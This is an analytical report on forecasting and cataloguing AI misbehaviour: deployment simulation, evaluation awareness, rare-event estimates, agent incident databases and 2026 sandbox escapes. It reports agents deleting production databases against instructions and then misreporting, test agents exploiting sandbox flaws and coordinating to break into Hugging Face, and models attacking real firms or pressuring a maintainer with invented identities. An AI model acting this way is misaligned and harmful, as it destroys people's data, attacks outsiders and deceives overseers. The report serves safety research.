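### Simulating an agent's tools

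The tool problem is worse for agents. To replay a request to find a plumber, the vendor of the email assistant would need the mailbox and the plumber's website as they were at the time. Connecting the unreleased model to a live mailbox would risk causing the harm that the vendor is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used its coding agent. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. They then used a third model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It misidentified the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the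 rate expected from guessing.

Realistic sessions are encouraging but do not guarantee accurate estimates of how often a model will misbehave. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting but did not later check them against its actual use.

OpenAI used both kinds of simulation before it released GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, estimates that about 0.056% of the model's replies would count as potential harassment before other safeguards intervened. It describes the method as experimental and subject to "sometimes significant biases". For coding agents, OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly all the misconduct was minor. In some cases, the model acted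 when the user had only asked a question. By December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways. They asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether a finished conversation came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested. They also searched for **metagaming**, which OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario.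 A model that reasons about whether hidden checks will catch it is metagaming, whether or not it identifies the scenario as a test.

| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
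| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 recognised almost every conventional test, largely from its format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was usually trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The 26.80% figure is not very typical because nearly all of it came from one large test, in which the model had a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. In several of the other scheming tests, the model never mentioned being tested. The simulation also had an advantage because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. A new model replaying an older model's conversations might detect that the earlier replies do not sound like its own.

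A model that is aware of being tested does not always behave better. During a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training, OpenAI found that the share of alignment test cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, but in many of these tests its rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed about the same. During later training, in a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about being watched.

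This uncertainty affects deployment simulation too, because the graders for several kinds of deception rely on the model's written reasoning. If future models reveal less of their intentions in that reasoning, the forecast and measured rates could agree closely and both be too low.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these chats, then compared the results with private records of real use.

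The old chats gave better forecasts than one might expect. The actual rate was within a factor of about 11 of the forecast in 95% of cases, across behaviours whose rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. With WildChat, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at roughly the same rate as in real use, even though the chats date from before the behaviour existed. In the main study's comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. In 63.9% of cases, WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

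It did much worse on the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools and promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors there at about 37 times those in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since the average error across all the misalignment categories was a factor of 3.6. The weakness still makes sense, because about two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

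Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that both covered, their ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. The rankings may agree because both reflect a model's general quality. The other companies would have to compare the rankings with their own records to learn whether either one predicts misbehaviour in use.

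### Behaviours too rare to appear

Deployment simulation can count only the failures that appear in its sample. OpenAI puts the lowest rate these experiments can measure at about one in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 200,000 messages is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 3 in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

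Finding a new kind of failure is harder than counting a known one, because the audit also has to recognise it. Williams and colleagues concluded that no new misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies, assuming their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. OpenAI tested whether its monitor for coding agents would catch kinds of misbehaviour missing from its instructions, by removing known categories from them. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderate, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious, the level that normally triggers human review.

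Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures that have not yet appeared. A model's replies vary, so a prompt that produces no harmful answer on the first attempt might produce one on the hundredth. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its **elicitation probability**. Two prompts that both look safe after one attempt may have very different elicitation probabilities. Testers can measure this probability by running the same prompt many times or, for one particular answer, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to it.

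Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. It is roughly what one would expect from the worst of n prompts. Jones and colleagues use a result from the statistics of extreme values, which implies that under certain conditions

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

for large n, where C and k are constants. They fit the curve to the ten most dangerous prompts in a test, then read off Q(n) for a much larger n. In the invented example below, −ln Q(n) halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

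| Number of prompts | −ln Q(n) | Chance that the worst prompt succeeds on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A tester who tried each of 1,000 prompts once would probably see no misbehaviour. But the tester could use the first two rows to forecast that 100,000 prompts would include one that causes misbehaviour in about one of every seven attempts.

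The risk of a harmful answer can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then compared forecasts made from small samples with results from the larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. The average error there was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. Most of these probabilities were tiny, however. The forecasts were too low only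 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they can lead a developer to think a model is safe.

Those tests mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one specified sentence. In a smaller and more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for any useful instructions. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

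OpenAI checked its forecasts against real use, while Jones and colleagues checked theirs against larger samples of the same artificial prompts. Their largest sample was at most a thousand times the size of the test, and forecasting for a popular chatbot would require extrapolating much further. Jones and colleagues also assume that the prompts used in testing and those sent after release come from the same source. That assumption fails if an attacker learns from each refusal or customers find a new use for the product.

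Later work addresses the problem more directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of an individual rare event by steering the search through the model's internal activity. It also cautions that a tester can find a failure without learning how likely it is. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for drawing likely examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers can see before release what the failure would look like and what triggers it.

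## What catalogues of agent incidents show

OpenAI could check its forecasts because it has records of what ChatGPT did after release. Outsiders studying how agents fail in use mostly have to rely on publicly reported cases. Several research groups have collected such cases, and their catalogues show kinds of harm that many tests do not cover. The catalogues are much less useful for estimating how likely any harm is.

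### What the catalogues count

Four collections deal mainly with agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 199 incidents and rebuilds many of them, using a system called ROGUE-AI, to see whether current models would make the same mistakes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 records. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 695 incidents by how independently the system acted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 reports of coding agents misusing files.

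| Catalogue | Where the cases came from | What qualified | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROGUE-AI, 199 incidents | Web searches by AI agents, covering January 2025 to October 2026 | An action the agent chose did harm or achieved an attacker's goal, including in demonstrations and vendors' tests | Two AI models, with a third settling disagreements |
| Agent Incident Registry, 487 records | 17 kinds of source, such as security advisories, press and court records, from 2022 to September 2026 | A source and a quotation support the event, which may be a demonstration | One person, then a second who could see the first one's labels |
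| Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 695 incidents | Two public databases of AI incidents, as of June 2026 | A deployed system caused an actual failure or harm while dealing with people | Two researchers |
| Zhong and colleagues, 290 reports | Mostly bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, from February 2024 to March 2026 | An agent misused files, or had a flaw that would allow it | Researchers and an AI agent, with the researchers reviewing its labels |

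The totals cannot be added together because the collections overlap and use different definitions of an incident. The registry includes EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw described earlier, although no customer lost data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues left out cases without harm, but their broad definition of an agent includes a Bing chatbot that declared its love for a journalist. Of the file reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack and 83 describe only a weakness.

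Press reports can also be wrong. When Wang, Alam and colleagues had AI agents compare 253 collected reports with the most detailed sources available, 76 needed correcting and two conflicted with their sources. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

### Attackers in demonstrations, mistakes in use

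Injected instructions are the most common cause of incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, but they caused almost none of the incidents that did harm in real use.

| Main cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed instructions from an untrusted source | 82 | 2 |
| It took a high-impact step that nobody had to confirm | 27 | 21 |
| It went beyond its task | 27 | 10 |
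| It acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database | 25 | 23 |
| It broke an explicit rule | 8 | 7 |
| Other causes | 30 | 9 |

Of the 72 incidents in the wild, 62 involved no attacker and only two were prompt injections. The overall total differs so much because it includes 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, 76 of them prompt injections. The labels are imperfect. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it agreed about whether there was an attacker in 66 cases but about the cause in only 55. Errors on that scale could not make prompt injections a majority of the 72 incidents.

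The other catalogues fit this pattern. In the registry, 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker did real harm, compared with five of the 285 records from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. In the file reports, prompt injection contributed to 21 of the 290 cases, while actions that did not match what the user wanted contributed to 130.

Kumar and colleagues used their registry to check the coverage of InjecAgent, a well-known benchmark. It combines 17 tools a user might employ with 62 attacks, giving 1,054 test cases. All of them are prompt injections, and they cover three of the registry's 12 kinds of system: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents. The score therefore doesn't measure whether an agent deletes the wrong folder when no one is attacking it. InjecAgent is meant to test injection, so this gap is not a fault in the test, but it limits what a buyer can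 conclude from the score.

The small number of recorded thefts does not prove that injection is harmless, because people quickly notice a deleted database but may not notice that their data has been copied. Users noticed the harm to their files immediately in 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell. In another 8%, the user never found out. These cases typically involved silent credential theft that security researchers had uncovered. Similar thefts that no researcher investigated would be missing from every catalogue.

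### Whether autonomous agents do more harm

Among 336 registry records in which a generative AI system acted, the share with real harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. This appears to support the claim that risk rises with autonomy. The table separates records of events in use from records of researchers' disclosures and demonstrations.

| Autonomy | All records with real harm | Records from use | Harm among records from use | Harm among records from research |
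|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, most records from use involve harm, but hardly any from research do. The rise from 8% to 54% therefore mostly reflects where the records came from. Autonomy could still increase harm, since agents that do more damage would also produce more records from use. To find out, an analyst would need to know how many agents were running at each level of autonomy.

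Wang, Zhu and colleagues coded 453 of their incidents as low autonomy, meaning that a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy. All 12 kinds of failure they identified occurred at both levels, but the levels differed in what the user could do about them. In 60 incidents, somebody could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these were at high autonomy. The researchers conclude that how much a user can see, stop and undo depends on how people deploy the system as well as on its model. They draw no conclusions from the size of the counts, because the data include only incidents that people reported.

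### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a company called SaaStr. The agent had credentials for it and, according to the incident report, did its development work on a database shared with the live site.

SaaStr's founder declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeatedly told Replit's agent to change nothing without permission. The agent ran destructive commands anyway and misreported what it had done. It later wrote, "I deleted the entire database without permission", and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

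PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database while working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for trying out changes. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports that the agent also deleted the backups stored with the database.

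The agent had run into a problem with its credentials. According to Crane's account, as quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, it searched for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion took about nine seconds. PocketOS had obtained the token to manage web domains, but the token also let its holder delete production data.

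Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived token on disk. Deletions through Railway's API took effect immediately and could not be undone, while deletions through its dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent also had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. After the deletion, the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had acted to "fix" the credential problem. Such explanations are weak evidence, since in ROGUE-AI's tests Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

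Crane at first said that three months of reservations were gone, but two days after the deletion announced that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper gave the same figure in a statement quoted in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), and said that Railway keeps disaster backups as well as users' own. The lasting damage was therefore an outage of about 30 hours. A catalogue based on Crane's first account would have recorded a permanent loss of data.

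### What a permissions review would have predicted

A permissions review of the Replit agent would probably have identified the danger, because the agent could write to the live database and the freeze was an instruction that no setting enforced. The reviewer could have seen that the agent was able to destroy live data, but could not have predicted that it would do so in July. The same warning would apply to every other agent with production credentials, and nobody has counted how many of them caused no harm.

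The PocketOS incident would have been harder to predict. A reviewer working from documents would have seen an agent assigned to a staging environment and a token meant for web domains, and would have wrongly concluded that both were limited to those uses. After trying a deletion in Railway's dashboard, the reviewer might also have wrongly recorded that mistakes could be undone for 48 hours. To find the danger, the reviewer would have had to search the agent's files for credentials and check what each one allowed through the API.

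The file reports suggest that it is common for a restriction to cover an agent's built-in file tools but not its command line. This gap appeared in 77 of the 290 cases, and a similar one let Antigravity's model read a password file.

### What a test would have predicted

A prompt injection test would not have covered either deletion, because neither involved an attacker. A more suitable test would have given the agent an ordinary task and access to live data. Wang, Alam and colleagues later built such a test for Replit. A simulated user asks the agent to repair a broken search feature during a code freeze. The project's own tests use the production database, so running them to check the repair deletes 1,206 live records. A control scenario differs only in that the tests use a temporary database.

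Current models deleted the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, which is good evidence that the shared database can cause such a deletion. Two commercial coding agents, Codex running GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked for permission and did no harm in three sessions each. But three sessions without harm are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%, and Sonnet 4.6 deleted the records in one of three sessions when it ran in the researchers' own software.

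Wang, Alam and colleagues built 108 tests in this way, covering 96 incidents. Five current models did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the reported hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. Differences in the tests' tasks and surroundings explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. For these incidents, an assessor would learn far more from the agent's task and surroundings than from which of the five models it uses.

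That finding favours design-based assessment, but the researchers built every test around a hazard that had already caused trouble, and all five models were recent. Older or weaker models repeated 23 incidents that none of the five repeated. Harm rates also varied more between models when the tests used injected instructions, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 28% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The tests also help to explain why the instructions failed at Replit and PocketOS. In the scenarios that the models failed most often, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions when the user's message repeated the rule. When a note after each tool's output named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell to one session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of sessions for the other models. But somebody has to know about the hazard to write such a note, and apparently nobody at PocketOS knew about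 it.

A test can also miss a danger that has already caused harm. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent reportedly deleted and recreated a computing environment, which took down a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. When Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated the incident, GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in 30 repeated sessions. They think such deletions are hard to recreate because reports describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it. A company testing its agent before release has a similar problem, because it doesn't know which sequence of events will lead to harm.

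### Why a count is not a risk

Suppose that 90% of recorded incidents involve agents with broad permissions. It is tempting to conclude that broad permissions are dangerous, but that depends on how many agents have them. The **relative risk** is the incident rate among agents with broad permissions divided by the rate among the rest. If a share q of all agents has broad permissions, and all agents get equal use, then

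relative risk = (0.9 / q) / (0.1 / (1 − q)) = 9(1 − q) / q.

| Share of agents with broad permissions | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.09 |

Suppose 90% of the incidents in a catalogue involve agents with broad permissions. The incident rate for those agents could still be higher or lower than for others, depending on how many agents have broad permissions. If half of all agents have them, their incident rate is nine times that of the others. If 90% have them, the rates are equal. If 99% have them, their rate is about one eleventh of the others'.

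Even a relative risk of 9 would not prove that broad permissions caused the incidents, since people may give such permissions to the agents that do the most difficult work. Uneven reporting can also distort the figure. If incidents involving broad permissions are three times as likely as other incidents to become public, a calculated relative risk of 9 corresponds to a true one of 3.

The 90% is invented, and the Agent Incident Registry lacks the data needed to replace it with a real figure. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487 records, and in 390 of them it is unclear from the sources whether any safeguard worked. The registry's contents also depend heavily on who publishes. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the autonomy comparison, and leaving those records out raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%.

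*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons why catalogues are incomplete. Some definitions of an incident include near misses, while others, such as the EU's definition of a "serious incident", require harm. AI has no widely used system for reporting near misses, although other high-risk industries routinely collect such reports. Companies' automatic monitoring also leaves gaps. In one study of AI cloud services that the paper cites, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

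### Looking for exposure data

Counts of publicised incidents can be misleading, as data on self-driving cars show. California requires companies that test these cars to report both collisions and miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the official collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on the media. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded up to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, so a month with many publicised incidents was barely more likely to have many collisions.

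Adjusting for mileage also changes how the trend looks. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of publicised incidents stayed roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall, though the fall was not statistically significant. Checking for such a fall requires mileage data as well as incident counts.

None of the four agent catalogues has a measure of use equivalent to mileage. The number of ROGUE-AI incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, or people may have used them more, or reporters may have taken more interest. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. The catalogue links 53 incidents to Anthropic's products, 50 to OpenAI's and 22 to Google's, and Wang, Alam and colleagues suspect that these totals reflect the size and openness of each company's user base.

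Researchers sometimes estimate exposure with a substitute measure. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of people who had starred eight popular tools on GitHub, with older stars counting for less. Stars measure interest in a tool, not how many fake videos people make with it. A similar measure for coding agents would not show whether users had given them production credentials.

The total number of users would help analysts estimate an average incident rate, but it would not show whether broad permissions raise that rate. To find that out, they would need counts of sessions or actions, broken down by what the agent could access and whether a person approved its steps. Vendors are probably best placed to produce these counts, since OpenAI was able to replay its own staff's coding sessions.

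### What companies had told investors

Company filings can also be used to check whether firms had warned of a type of harm before it happened. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and 9,001 incidents, not only those involving agents. A language model sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event.

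| | Had disclosed this type of risk before | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed it after the incident** | 845 | 99 |
| **Did not disclose it after** | 7 | 950 |

Companies had therefore warned of the type of harm in 852 cases (45%), and in half of all cases they never warned of it. As forecasts, the filings had 852 hits and 1,049 misses. False alarms are again not counted, so a company that listed all 24 types of risk in every filing would have no misses.

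The matching was also generous, since a general warning that AI can be inaccurate could count as disclosing a particular chatbot's mistake. The share of incidents of a type that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become better at foreseeing incidents, or they may only have listed more risks.

Disclosure depended strongly on the kind of harm. Filings before or after the incident covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Differences in how much companies disclose explain only part of this gap. In filings made before the incidents, the figures were 62% and 1%, but they became 54% and 29% when Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents in the same year.

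A company may have foreseen a harm even if its filings don't warn of it. The law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and a harm to the public may cost the company nothing. An assessor who relies on these filings will therefore learn more about risks to the company than about risks to other people.

Filings are an even poorer source for a catalogue of incidents. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, and the study did not cover private firms such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

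## Test environments believed to be isolated

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests, before any customer was involved. Developers measure how well a new model can attack computer systems by giving it hacking exercises, usually after switching off the safeguards that would make it refuse. They rely mostly on design to keep these exercises harmless. The model works in a **sandbox**, a computer isolated from the internet and from the developer's other machines. If the isolation holds, the model cannot harm outsiders, however it behaves.

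In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) nevertheless acted against outside people and systems. The three organisations had made different mistakes.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff assumed | The models could not reach the internet or one another | The models had no internet access | The models would use the internet only to get tools for their task |
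| What was true | The boundary had flaws, which the models found | The internet was open all along | Some models used it to target real people and projects |
| When it happened | July, after precursors from May | From January | 25–28 July |
| When staff noticed | 19 July | 23 July, and August for one case | 28 July |

### A boundary that did not hold

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release on ExploitGym, an exercise in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and offline, in a sandbox that staff had tested and validated. However, the agents could install software from a shared internal service that had a limited internet connection.

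From 8 July, agents used previously unknown flaws in the service to get online, and they also used the service to leave messages for one another. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained administrator-level control of part of the platform's infrastructure. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, after investigating an alert from the day before.

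A design guarantee holds only if its boundary does, and here capable models got through the boundary without anyone changing a permission. A simple connection test would have suggested that the sandbox was isolated, because it did block direct connections. Someone reading the design could have noticed that every "isolated" machine shared a service with an outside connection. They would then have identified a possible route out, but not the unknown flaws that made it usable.

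The exercise itself gave agents a reason to look for a way out. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates from these figures that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as any other:

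(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. Testing one agent at a time could not have shown how readily agents would follow one another.

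In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to help. Many of the others already had the answer but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, and were looking for information about the scoring. The break-in did not improve their results.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the events in May and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and it could remove non-public information from the published account. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. They caught several errors in its work and expect others remain.

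The July results also do not predict how ChatGPT will behave. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, giving the model ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

### A specification that was false

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for supposedly isolated exercises in which a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three such incidents in 141,006 runs. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break through any barrier to reach it.

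- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

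An assessor who read the instructions would have recorded the network as closed, but trying to open an outside connection from each environment would have revealed the mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. All the known incidents occurred in exercises from the same partner, so they are not independent evidence of how often such mistakes occur.

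Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000, though one incident took place over four separate runs, so six runs were involved. The 141,006 were runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic does not say how many had a live connection, or in how many the model had trouble reaching its intended target. The rate among those runs could be much higher, so 1 in 47,000 is not the chance that a model with an open connection will attack an outsider.

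The first count of incidents was also incomplete. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found transcripts of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. Anthropic reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

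### Anthropic's changing explanation

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs the model during a test.) It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. On 31 August it named two alignment problems alongside the security failure. In its fuller assessment in September, it called them biased reasoning, in which a model ignores or misreads evidence that it is on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

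Researchers produced much of the new evidence by restarting a model partway through an incident and changing what it saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they made it clearer that the internet was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 shown a single piece of the evidence out of context were much more likely than the original to judge it real. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

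The experiments also weakened the most encouraging finding from July. Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop its attack as a reason for cautious optimism, but the model continued in most of the reruns.

The operational explanation is correct but incomplete. A sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, but that does not show that the models were safe and only the network was at fault. Evaluation awareness did not make the models behave better here, since models that described their surroundings as a test harmed real companies.

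### Access granted on purpose

UK AISI's test environment matched its specification. *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

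In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

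A list of the agents' permissions would have shown that they could contact strangers, but AISI wrongly assumed that they would not. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. It also did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with safety training.

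Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. That implies unsanctioned behaviour in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). But the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left in public.

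Some of the agents had faulty instructions, which led them to believe they could not solve the exercise within its limits. This cannot be the whole explanation, because agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way.

### Which earlier behaviour was a warning

OpenAI had the clearest warnings, because similar behaviour had already occurred in the same research environment.

| Date | What happened | Response |
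|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and around this time an internal team saw both the messages and some of the forbidden access | The significance was not apparent to those who later led the response in July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the exercise need not stop |
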